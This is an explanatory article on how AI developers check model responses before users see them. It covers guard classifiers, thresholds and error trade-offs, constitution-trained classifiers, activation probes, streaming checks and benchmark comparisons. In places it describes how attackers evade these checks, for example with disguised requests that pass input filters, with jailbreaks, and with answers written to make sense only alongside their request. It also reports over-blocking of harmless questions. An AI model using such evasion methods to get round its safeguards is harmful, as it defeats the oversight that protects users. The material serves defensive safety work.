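# Checking and revising AI responses before the user sees them

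## What is an output check, and where does it sit?

An output check is an automatic step that evaluates text an AI model has written before the user sees it and determines what happens to the text next. The checks covered here are for language models, which produce written answers to written requests and power chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. An answer is a draft response until the user sees it. If the draft passes the check, the system shows it to the user. If it fails, the system may block it, rewrite it, send it to a stronger check or hand the request to a different model.

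Most output checks use a classifier, a model that assigns text to a category such as "harmful" or "harmless". A classifier that is itself a language model is called a guard model. The classifier is separate from the model that writes the answers, so a developer can tighten, loosen or remove the check without changing that model.

### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives instructions for making mustard as an example of content that a system should allow, and instructions for making mustard gas, a chemical weapon, as an example of content that it should not.

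Each question first goes through the input check, which screens the request itself. The sandwich question passes, but the weapon question is most likely blocked before the main model writes a response. But suppose the second user has disguised the question well enough that the input check lets it through.

The model now writes a draft one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, it processes the request and the text so far, computes which tokens could plausibly come next, and adds one of them to the draft. No finished answer exists until the model has written it, so a check can't inspect one in advance, and a draft that begins harmlessly can turn harmful later. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a large model that writes the answer and smaller models that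 screen prompts and outputs while the user waits.

The output check then reads the draft, often together with the request. The mustard recipe passes. If the model has refused the disguised question, the refusal passes too, since a refusal is harmless whatever prompted it. If the model has started to give weapon instructions, the draft fails. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, says the guard only provides a signal. The surrounding application may then stop the response, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review.

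Real systems can have more steps than this. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, adds two between the input check and the draft. One sorts the request by what the user wants, and the other looks for supporting evidence when the question calls for it. The output check still runs after the model has written the response and before delivery, and it either releases the response or blocks it.

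An input check alone is not enough, because a request is a poor predictor of the response. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns, several paragraphs in, into instructions for making something dangerous. They also point out that a model often works from text the user never wrote, such as web pages and documents, and that this text can contain its own instructions. Conversely, a request for arson techniques may get a safe answer about how investigators examine fires. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a guard model classifies a prompt as safe when it reads the prompt alone, but correctly flags it when it also reads the response. The advantage of an input check is that it saves computation, because the main model never processes a rejected request.

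### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier usually produces a score that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mustard recipe might get 0.02, the weapon instructions 0.97, and a school essay on gas attacks in the First World War 0.60. The score has no effect until the developer picks a threshold, above which the system treats a draft as failing. The essay would be blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but allowed through at 0.9.

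The threshold for flagging harm can depend on how much text the classifier has to judge. The guard from Lenin and colleagues scores every token and flags harm if a single token reaches 0.975 or if two in a row reach 0.70.

A false positive is a harmless request or response that the check flags. Lenin and colleagues list some caused by vocabulary alone, such as a guard flagging "kill the lights". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, the safety filters around Claude Fable 5 handed a user over to a less capable model for asking "What is protein?", though the same question later got a normal response. A false negative is a harmful response that the check lets through. Users notice false positives and complain about them, but false negatives are much harder to count because the check didn't flag them.

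Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 drafts, 100 of them harmful, checked by the same classifier at two thresholds.

| What the check does | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmful draft (correct) | 95 | 80 |
| Shows a harmful draft (false negative) | 5 | 20 |
| Blocks a harmless draft (false positive) | 198 | 20 |
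| Shows a harmless draft (correct) | 9,702 | 9,880 |

The higher threshold lets through 178 more harmless answers and 15 more harmful ones. Whether it is better depends on what those 15 contain. A developer might well accept the lower threshold and the resulting complaints to block weapons instructions, but almost nobody would do so to block mild profanity. Only a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once.

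At the lower threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless drafts, but about two thirds of the drafts it blocks are harmless because harmless drafts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If only 10 of the 10,000 drafts were harmful, the classifier would block about 200 harmless drafts to catch nine or ten harmful ones.

### Why check a model that already has safety training?

Developers also use safety training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) so that the model refuses or answers safely without outside help. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to refuse requests that involve producing biological or chemical weapons. If such training always worked, an output check would add little except delay and false positives.

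A model's safeguards don't always work. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field instead of only one. Developers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. Some developers pay outsiders to do this. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its real-time defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

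In an automated test from early 2025, Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had only its training to protect it, 86% of the prompts succeeded. With classifiers on both the requests and the responses, the figure fell to 4.4%. Anthropic chose the prompts to be hard, so the 86% doesn't reflect ordinary use. The test also doesn't show how much of the drop came from the output classifier and how much from the input classifier.

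Newer models are better at resisting jailbreaks without an output check. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's training, and an attacker can usually try more than once. So the case for adding an output check is probably weaker than it was in 2025, at least on this kind of test, but it still holds.

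There are also reasons that have little to do with jailbreaks, such as how quickly the rules can be changed. *SAFESHIELD* keeps the moderation rules in a configuration that the deploying organisation controls, so the organisation can revise the safeguards or swap in a different language model without retraining anything. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal guard model that reads a written policy each time it judges a text, so the company can change the policy in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier.

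Another is that a developer can give different users different checks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. Training can do some of this too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests when an account looks risky. But lifting a filter for a laboratory the company has vetted seems much simpler than training a second model for it.

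### Checking before display and monitoring afterwards

An output check in the strict sense acts on a draft before the user sees it. Monitoring means reviewing conversations after the user has received the answer. It can't withdraw the answer, but it can lead to a warning, a closed account or a better classifier.

An output check must be quick and use little computation, because the user is waiting and the check runs on an enormous volume of text. Monitoring happens later, and Anthropic notes that monitoring classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they don't face the same limits on delay and computation. Monitoring can also cover more than one conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an influence operation that no check on a single draft could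 detect, because each message looks innocent on its own.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's safeguards blog, describes a recent example of monitoring. After Claude responds, the system appends a short instruction asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then gives a brief verdict covering the kind of harm, a priority for human review and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are measured against another classifier, they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. The assessment comes right after the response but doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations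 that may involve harmful activity* reports that it flags conversations for investigation, and that Anthropic leaves blocking to its real-time safeguards.

Companies' names for these systems don't reliably show whether they are checks or monitoring. OpenAI's "misalignment monitoring" for Astra includes classifiers that automatically stop an action the user may not have authorised, which makes it closer to a check than to monitoring as defined here. Other cases fall in between, such as when OpenAI runs its slower guard model alongside the conversation, as it sometimes does, so the user doesn't have to wait for a verdict but the system can still interrupt if the verdict is bad. The useful question about any such system is how much the user could have read by the time it acts.

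### Where the idea came from, and where it stands in 2026

The history of output checks begins with the moderation of online posts. Websites that host user posts have long employed moderators to remove illegal, obscene or abusive material, and the major platforms came to combine software, user reports and human review. That software checks what users have written, often after others have read it. With a chatbot, the operator's own system writes the text, so the operator can withhold it before the user sees it.

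Between about 2020 and 2022, research groups began to put safety filters on experimental chatbots. Google's LaMDA, for example, generated several candidate replies and dropped those that scored as unsafe. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on moderation and a dataset that it was still using to test guard models in 2025. Classifiers from this period were trained on thousands of labelled examples but not on the written policy behind the labels, so changing the policy meant retraining them.

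By May 2025 Anthropic was using real-time classifiers in a released product to block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, alongside slower offline classifiers. Lenin and colleagues estimate that most commercial language model systems now have guard models on both the input and the output. They make guard models themselves, but their estimate fits what the largest developers describe.

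In the most capable models of 2026, output checks are a middle layer of protection. OpenAI lists Astra's protections against misuse for hacking as refusals learned in training, then system-level classifiers, then offline detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, explains that if one layer fails, another may still prevent the harm or alert the company in time to step in. For the risk that the model itself misbehaves without a malicious user, OpenAI calls the model's own alignment "the primary lever" and treats monitoring as an addition to it. Before Astra's release, the company warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

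## How does a classifier judge a draft?

A classifier has to distinguish harmless drafts, such as a mustard recipe, from harmful ones, such as weapon instructions. Developers build classifiers by fine-tuning a guard model on labelled examples, giving a general language model a written policy, asking the model that wrote the draft to assess it, or attaching an activation probe to that model.

### Four kinds of judge

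A fine-tuned guard model is an ordinary language model that a developer has trained further on a narrow task. The developer collects requests and responses, labels each response as safe or unsafe, and adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. The finished guard reads a draft, usually along with the request, and returns a label or a score. Training requires many examples. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on about 585,000 English responses, which is roughly half the number of samples used to train Qwen3Guard and about 1% of the number used to train Shieldstral, two open guard models they compare it with.

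A language model can judge a draft without labelled examples if the developer gives it a written policy followed by the draft and asks for a verdict. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. The model was released in October 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (weights). It returns a label and its reasoning, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. A reviewer can read the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong but shouldn't trust it completely, because OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the problems the company observed.

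This kind of judge shifts much of the effort to writing the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers how to word a policy and how long to make it. In March 2026 the company also published prewritten policies for services with teenage users, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computation and delay can make it impractical to run gpt-oss-safeguard on everything.

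The model that wrote the draft can also judge it. It rereads the conversation and gives a verdict in words, with no extra training. The self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues works this way, but it only flags conversations for later review. There is less evidence on using self-judgement to block drafts. The closest comparison comes from early 2025, when Anthropic prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to screen the requests and responses of a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic tried plain instructions, instructions to reason first, and instructions with 32 worked examples. All three let more jailbreaks through than classifiers fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused more harmless traffic, and cost more to run. When a model judges its own draft in the same conversation, a jailbreak that has changed how it answers could also change how it judges, because it reads the same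 text both times.

An activation probe scores each token using the numbers that the writing model computes internally as it processes that token, rather than the text itself. Training a probe requires labelled exchanges and access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model through an online service can't normally build one. Each new model also needs its own probe.

### Training a classifier from a constitution

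Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, are trained on labelled examples that a language model generates by following written rules. Collecting hundreds of thousands of such examples by hand is slow, and for chemical weapons it would mean paying people to write weapon instructions.

The first step is to write the rules, which list harmful and harmless topics. For chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering any Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention), as well as evading the controls on buying and exporting these chemicals. The harmless list is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works, everyday tasks with no chemistry in them, such as making a sandwich, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as running a Ponzi scheme. Ponzi schemes are on the harmless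 list because this classifier only has to recognise chemical weapons, and other safeguards cover fraud.

Next, a language model writes requests that cover every category on both lists, and then harmful and harmless responses to them. An ordinary chat model would refuse much of this work, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which it trained to be useful but not to refuse. Even that model sometimes refuses. A second model finds and removes those refusals, because a refusal labelled as weapon instructions would mislead the classifier.

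The third step creates more examples by changing the wording of existing ones but not their meaning. Software translates them into other languages, paraphrases them, varies the surrounding instructions, applies known jailbreak styles, and combines these changes. Each new version keeps the label of the original. More kinds of rewording, more training data, and a larger classifier generally helped catch more harmful text at the same false positive rate.

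For an earlier prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks and added those to the training set. It left this data out when training the chemical weapons classifiers because the examples meant to be harmless were too close to the harmful categories, which made the labels noisy.

Training on harmless examples reduces false positives and also helps classifiers catch attacks. When Anthropic removed the data generated from the harmless list and kept only a fixed pool of ordinary requests and responses, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks. Putting the data back improved robustness by more than 40%. This is probably because developers set the blocking threshold to keep false positives under a limit. A classifier that confuses chemistry homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, which lets more real weapons content through. Leaving out any one of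 the three harmless groups hurt performance, particularly for the output classifier. Preliminary experiments suggested that developers could improve the list over time by adding topics the previous version had wrongly blocked and training again.

The last step is fine-tuning. The best results came from starting with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku with safety training did worse, and Anthropic suspects this is because they had already learned a different idea of harm. For example, a model that has learned to treat all talk of explosives as dangerous has to unlearn that before it can apply a narrower rule. A model that judges its own drafts could have the same problem, since it has also had safety training.

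The input classifier judges a request by predicting the next word, in effect "harmful" or "not harmful". The output classifier instead produces a number at every token that estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. Predicting a word was somewhat more accurate for both requests and responses, but Anthropic chose the number for responses because it made it simpler to check them while the model is still writing.

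Lenin and colleagues apply the same general method much more broadly. Their constitution has 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories in total. Several models write the training responses so that the guard doesn't just learn to recognise one model's style.

### Reading the response together with its request

The output classifier in that first system read only the response, which was a limitation because answers often leave out what the question already said. Without the question, "Yes, but double the quantities for a larger batch" could be about pancakes or something harmful. In later tests, attackers exploited this by getting the model to write answers that made sense only alongside the request. The input classifier didn't help because it never saw the answers.

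An exchange classifier reads both the request and the response. Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes one that first assesses the request alone. It then reads the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes them, each time with the whole conversation before it. This classifier replaced an earlier pair, one for requests and one for responses. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it continued reading into the response. It used about 50% more compute than the pair, but red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious failures per attempt.

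Giving a classifier the request creates a different risk, that it will judge the request and ignore the response. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. In its training data, 98% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without using anything after that token.

To test for this, they built 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one turned harmful partway through and the other never did. The guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the harmless one, a mistake that a guard that read responses badly would sometimes make but a guard that looks only at the request can't. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harmful part began.

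Labelling more borderline responses as safe halved the false positive rate, but it also reduced the share of harmful responses the guard caught by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had learned to treat whole topics as safe. Training the guard on 106,043 new responses, in which each safe response had an unsafe counterpart to the same request, worked better. The same model had to write both. In an earlier attempt with different writers, accuracy on the test pairs rose to 88% but benchmark scores barely moved, and Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to tell the writers apart.

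They then trained a copy of the guard on the new pairs and averaged its weights with the original's. False positives on six benchmarks fell from 1,465 to 912. Averaging was a compromise. In an earlier round, the averaged model scored better on the benchmarks than the retrained copy alone, but it caught only 47.6% of the responses that turned harmful midway, compared with the copy's 72.6%. The released guard therefore probably still misses many such responses.

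How much this shortcut matters depends on what the classifier is for. Anthropic's exchange classifier is supposed to stop harmful requests, so flagging an exchange because of the request is often correct. But a guard that is meant to let through a safe answer to an alarming question fails if it flags the answer because of the question.

### Reading the model's internal states

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers carry information about what the text means in context, which the model uses to choose the next token. A probe is a classifier that reuses these activations. Anthropic trained one on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activations from every layer into one list for each token.

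Call that list aₜ for token t. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

The raw score zₜ can be any number. The logistic function turns it into a probability:

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives 0.95 and a score of −3 gives 0.05. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and doesn't change Claude.

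A single token can produce a misleading score, and a single flag stops the response. So during training the probe averages the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens before it applies the logistic function:

mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 12 and the fifteen before it score −3 each. Alone, that token would give a probability of almost 1. The average over all sixteen is about −2.1, which gives 0.11. Harmful text tends to score high on many tokens in a row, so its average stays high. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then needs to store only one number between tokens.

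The labels are a harder problem because each training exchange has one label y for the whole text, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, but the probe has to score every token. Ordinary training applies the same label at every position, with a penalty of −log(p) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0.

Now take two responses that share a harmless opening. Response A goes on to something harmful and response B doesn't. At any token in the opening, the probe sees exactly the same activations in both cases, so it must give the same p. The total penalty is

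−log(p) − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score of a harmless opening up to 0.5. If nine out of ten training responses with that opening ended badly, the score would go to 0.9. As a forecast of how the response will end, this is quite reasonable. But the check needs to know whether the text so far is harmful, and ordinary training gives it the wrong answer to that question.

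Anthropic's solution is to stop counting every token equally. Each position gets a weight that depends on its averaged score:

vₜ = e^(mₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(mₛ/τ)

The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is then the weighted sum of the penalties:

L = Σₜ vₜ × penalty(y, mₜ)

The sums start at the sixteenth token, the first with a full average. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. When τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and when it is very large, all positions count equally. The probe uses τ = 1.

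In an invented example, a harmful response has three scored positions. Two are in the harmless opening, with averaged scores of −3, and one is in the harmful part, with a score of 4. The ordinary penalties are 3.05, 3.05 and 0.02, so nearly all of the penalty comes from the opening, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. With the new weights, each opening position counts for 0.0009 of the total and the harmful one for 0.998. The loss drops from an average of 2.04 to 0.02, and the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless.

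If the same three scores came from a harmless response, the 4 would be a false alarm. Its penalty is 4.02 and it gets almost all the weight, so the loss is 4.01, compared with 1.37 for a plain average. The method is designed to add a large loss for a high score anywhere in a harmless response, but little for a low score early in a harmful one.

Lenin and colleagues deal with the shared opening by changing the labels instead. They mark the point where each harmful response becomes harmful, label the tokens before it as safe and the tokens after it as unsafe, and give extra weight to tokens close to the change. This gives the guard a correct label at every position, but it requires finding that point in each harmful response, whereas Anthropic's method needs only one label per exchange. For the paired responses, they generated the opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew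 exactly where the change was. For the original training set, another model had to locate it.

Anthropic tested the parts of its design on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attempts were all kept out of the training data. It set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured how many attacks still succeeded. Averaging and the weighted loss each reduced the attack success rate, and using both reduced it most. Results improved as the averaging window grew to about 16 tokens and got worse beyond that. Using all the layers reduced the attack success rate to about 1.4%, while every version with fewer layers did worse. The weighted loss also beat two alternatives from the 2025 work that train on the highest score so far instead of the current one.

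On the same test, the probe, which amounts to one weighted sum per token, beat a small separate classifier and almost matched one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, using a tiny fraction of the compute. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which a threshold set on general chat doesn't show. The test also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after the harmful part had appeared, so the real attack success rates may be higher.

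The probe also makes different mistakes from a classifier that reads text. Its ranking of the red-team exchanges was less similar to the Haiku classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings were to each other. A weighted average of the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked better than either score alone. Anthropic chose the weights using the test data, which would normally inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

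### How open guard models compare

Anthropic doesn't release its classifiers, so outsiders can only compare guard models that are publicly available. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) established the approach of using one language model to check requests and responses against a list of risk categories. Google released ShieldGemma, built on its Gemma models, in 2024. WildGuard, released the same year, also reports whether a response is a refusal. This is useful because a refusal and a harmful answer can follow the same request but need opposite verdicts.

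Precision is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a guard can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. The table gives the average F1 scores that Lenin and colleagues report over six English benchmarks of responses. They measured only their own guard and took the other figures from earlier reports.

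| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | How it judges | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | Every token | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 and 8 | Complete response | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | Complete response, with a supplied policy | 82.5 |
| WildGuard (2024) | 7 | Complete response | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 | Every token | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | Complete response, with a supplied policy | 80.9 |
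| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | Complete response | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Complete response | 68.9 |
| ShieldGemma (2024) | 27 | Complete response | 65.6 |

HaloGuard leads Qwen3Guard by 0.06 points, but Lenin and colleagues chose its two thresholds by searching for the best values on the benchmarks themselves. When they chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, HaloGuard's average fell to 83.3, just below Qwen3Guard's. They had also designed the corrective training pairs around the guard's failures on these benchmarks, though they kept the benchmark responses out of the training data. Still, HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, seems to roughly match guards five to ten times its size.

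Across all 12,347 pooled benchmark responses, HaloGuard has a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 80.5%. It wrongly flags 14.3% of the harmless responses. These rates vary a lot between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of responses labelled harmful | False positive rate | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 50.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 55.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| BeaverTails | 57.4% | 18.3% | 19.4% |
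| XSTest-Response | 17.5% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 7.9% |
| WildGuardTest | 16.7% | 4.9% | 30.1% |

A false positive rate of 14.3% would be far too high for a check that blocks ordinary chat traffic. The benchmarks are harder than ordinary traffic because many of their harmless responses deal with sensitive subjects. They also contain far more harmful text, with nearly half of the pooled responses harmful. If only 1% of responses were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 84% to about 5%.

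Responses also seem harder to judge than requests. HaloGuard 2.0 scores 71.9 on the responses in WildGuardTest, while HaloGuard 1.0, an input guard of the same size from the same company, scores 95.9 on the requests. The gap is smaller on HarmBench and Aegis 2.0, but the scores on requests are still higher.

A separate multilingual version of HaloGuard averages an F1 of 83.1 across 17 languages, with a precision of 75.5%, a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 6.1%. Its F1 is 87.1 in English but drops to 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi, where the guard misses more than a fifth of the harmful responses.

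### When the labels are in dispute

All of these scores count a guard as wrong whenever it disagrees with the benchmark's label, even if the label is wrong. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of HaloGuard had made on the benchmarks, and concluded that only 66.6% were real mistakes by the guard. They attributed 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors having two causes. They were judging their own product by their own rules, so they may have been too generous to it. The released guard makes about 2,080 errors on the six benchmarks. If a third of those were also disputes about labels, they would amount to nearly 6% of all the responses. Even half that share would matter more than most of the gaps between the top scores in the table.

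A guard and a benchmark can label the same response differently because their policies differ, without either being wrong. HaloGuard's constitution treats a rude response as safe if it gives no harmful help, whereas some benchmarks count insults and slurs as harmful, so no guard can match both.

When labels are disputed, a guard also scores higher if its definition of harm happens to match the benchmark's. HaloGuard scores 81.7 on SafeRLHF, and the next best guard scores 70.5. Some of that lead may come from better judgement, but some probably comes from corrective training that brought HaloGuard's labels closer to SafeRLHF's. Disputed labels could also help explain why WildGuard, from 2024, still scores within about two points of the best guards of 2026. Progress may have been slow, or scores may be near the maximum these labels allow.

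Small changes in how a test is run can affect scores as much as the labels do. The smaller ShieldGemma model has an F1 of 46.8 on the multilingual benchmark in one report and 31.8 in another, which used a slightly different set of responses. When a guard reads a policy, its score also depends partly on the policy the tester wrote. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard has the highest score in the comparison on WildGuardTest, at 80.7, but its 75.2 on Aegis 2.0 is well behind the leaders. A policy closer to the Aegis labelling rules might raise its Aegis score.

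## Can a response be checked while it is being shown?

Most of the guards compared above read a complete response, but chat assistants usually stream responses, showing the text while the model is still writing it. An assistant can hold the whole response until it passes a check, release it in pieces that have each passed, or show each word as it is written and stop if a later check fails. The choice affects how long the user waits and how much harmful text the user can read before the system stops the response.

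### How long the user waits

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give formulas for the delay. SentGuard is a guard model that checks a response one sentence at a time. Suppose a response has N tokens and M sentences, the model writes v tokens per second, and each check takes D seconds. With no check at all, the response takes N/v seconds. If the system holds everything and checks once at the end, it takes

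T(end) = N/v + D

If the model stops after every sentence and waits for the verdict, it takes

T(pause) = N/v + M × D

The model can also carry on with the next sentence while the guard checks the one before. Then the total is

T(alongside) = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Here (N/M)/v is the time the model needs to write an average sentence. If a check takes less time than that, it finishes before the next sentence does, so Δ is zero and the check adds no delay. The final D remains because the model has nothing left to write during the last check.

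In their tests, the average response had 160 tokens and 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The sentences are short because SentGuard also cuts at commas. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, which is an assumption, the totals are:

- No check: 160/50 = 3.20 s
- Check at the end: 3.20 + 0.036 = 3.24 s
- Pause at each sentence: 3.20 + 16 × 0.036 = 3.78 s
- Check alongside: each sentence takes 0.2 s to write, so Δ = 0 and the total is 3.20 + 0.036 = 3.24 s

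Checking at the end and checking alongside take equally long in total, but checking alongside lets the user start reading much sooner. If the system holds the whole response until it has been checked, the first words appear after 3.24 seconds. If it releases each sentence as soon as that sentence passes, they appear after 0.2 + 0.036 ≈ 0.24 seconds.

The table also includes a hypothetical case in which the text turns harmful at token 61, the start of the seventh sentence. It shows how many harmful tokens the user sees if the guard flags that sentence, and how many if the guard misses it and flags the next one.

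| Timing | First words | Whole response | Harmful tokens seen, flagged at sentence 7 | Harmful tokens seen, flagged at sentence 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0 | 0 |
| Release checked sentences, pausing the model | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0 | 10 |
| Release checked sentences, checking alongside | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0 | 10 |
| Show at once, stop later | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | 12 | 22 |

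Showing text immediately makes the first words appear about 0.2 seconds sooner, but it exposes 12 tokens even when the guard's first verdict is correct, because the user sees the sentence's ten tokens as they arrive and the model writes about two more during the check. The time saved doesn't seem worth the risk if those tokens could contain something like a password or a home address. Pausing the model during the check also seems pointless at these speeds, since checking while the model keeps writing gives the same protection half a second faster.

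Holding the whole response until it has been checked makes the user wait longer as responses get longer. With a 1,000-token answer, the user would see nothing for 20 seconds, whereas checking sentence by sentence would still show the first sentence after 0.24 seconds. But when the guard needs several sentences to recognise harm, only holding the whole response protects the user.

Checking a response while the model writes it adds almost no delay until the model writes sentences faster than the guard can check them. With these figures, that happens above about 280 tokens a second. Even at 320 tokens a second, Yu and colleagues estimate a total delay of only about a tenth of a second. They calculated these delays by replaying finished responses with average values. A live system would probably do somewhat worse, because real sentences vary in length. When a piece is only one token long, for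 example, the guard has 20 milliseconds to do a check that takes 36.

Stopping early also saves computation, because the model doesn't finish a response that the system would have thrown away. Depending on the benchmark, SentGuard flagged harmful responses after reading 5% to 27% of their tokens on average, which saved 64 to 451 tokens per response.

### Two more ways to be wrong

A guard that checks a response before it is complete has less evidence for judging whether it is harmful. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. They point out that streaming adds two errors to the usual false positives and false negatives. The guard can stop a response too early, when the opening looks bad but the rest would have been harmless, or too late,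 after the user has already read the harmful part. Making the guard quicker to flag reduces late stops but causes more premature ones.

Checking more often also makes premature stops more likely. Suppose each check wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text and the errors are independent. Over 16 checks, the system would stop 1 − 0.995¹⁶ = 7.7% of harmless responses. The true figure would be lower because real errors aren't independent, and a guard that misclassifies one sentence will often misclassify the next in the same way. But the false positive rate measured on complete responses can still be far lower than the rate on streamed ones.

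Yu and colleagues tested guards by showing them responses with one more sentence added each time. They counted a harmless response as wrongly flagged if the guard flagged it at any point. On StreamSafe, a dataset they built for the purpose, WildGuard has an F1 of 95.4 when it reads complete responses. When it reads the same responses sentence by sentence, it wrongly flags 45% of the harmless ones. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete responses does equally badly. StreamSafe is unusually hard because its responses include the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard wrongly flags 11% of the harmless responses and Qwen3Guard wrongly flags 8%.

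SentGuard does better because its training data includes unfinished responses. For each harmful response, an annotation marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. Yu and colleagues train the guard to label an opening "safe" if it ends before that sentence and "unsafe" if it ends shortly after it. When they trained it on complete responses alone, it caught 61% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences. Adding the unfinished ones raised this to 89%.

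Across five benchmarks, SentGuard catches 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flags 7.4% of harmless ones. One benchmark, StreamSafe, comes from the same process as SentGuard's training data. The measure counts sentences from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins, so a guard gets full credit even if it flags a response before anything harmful has appeared.

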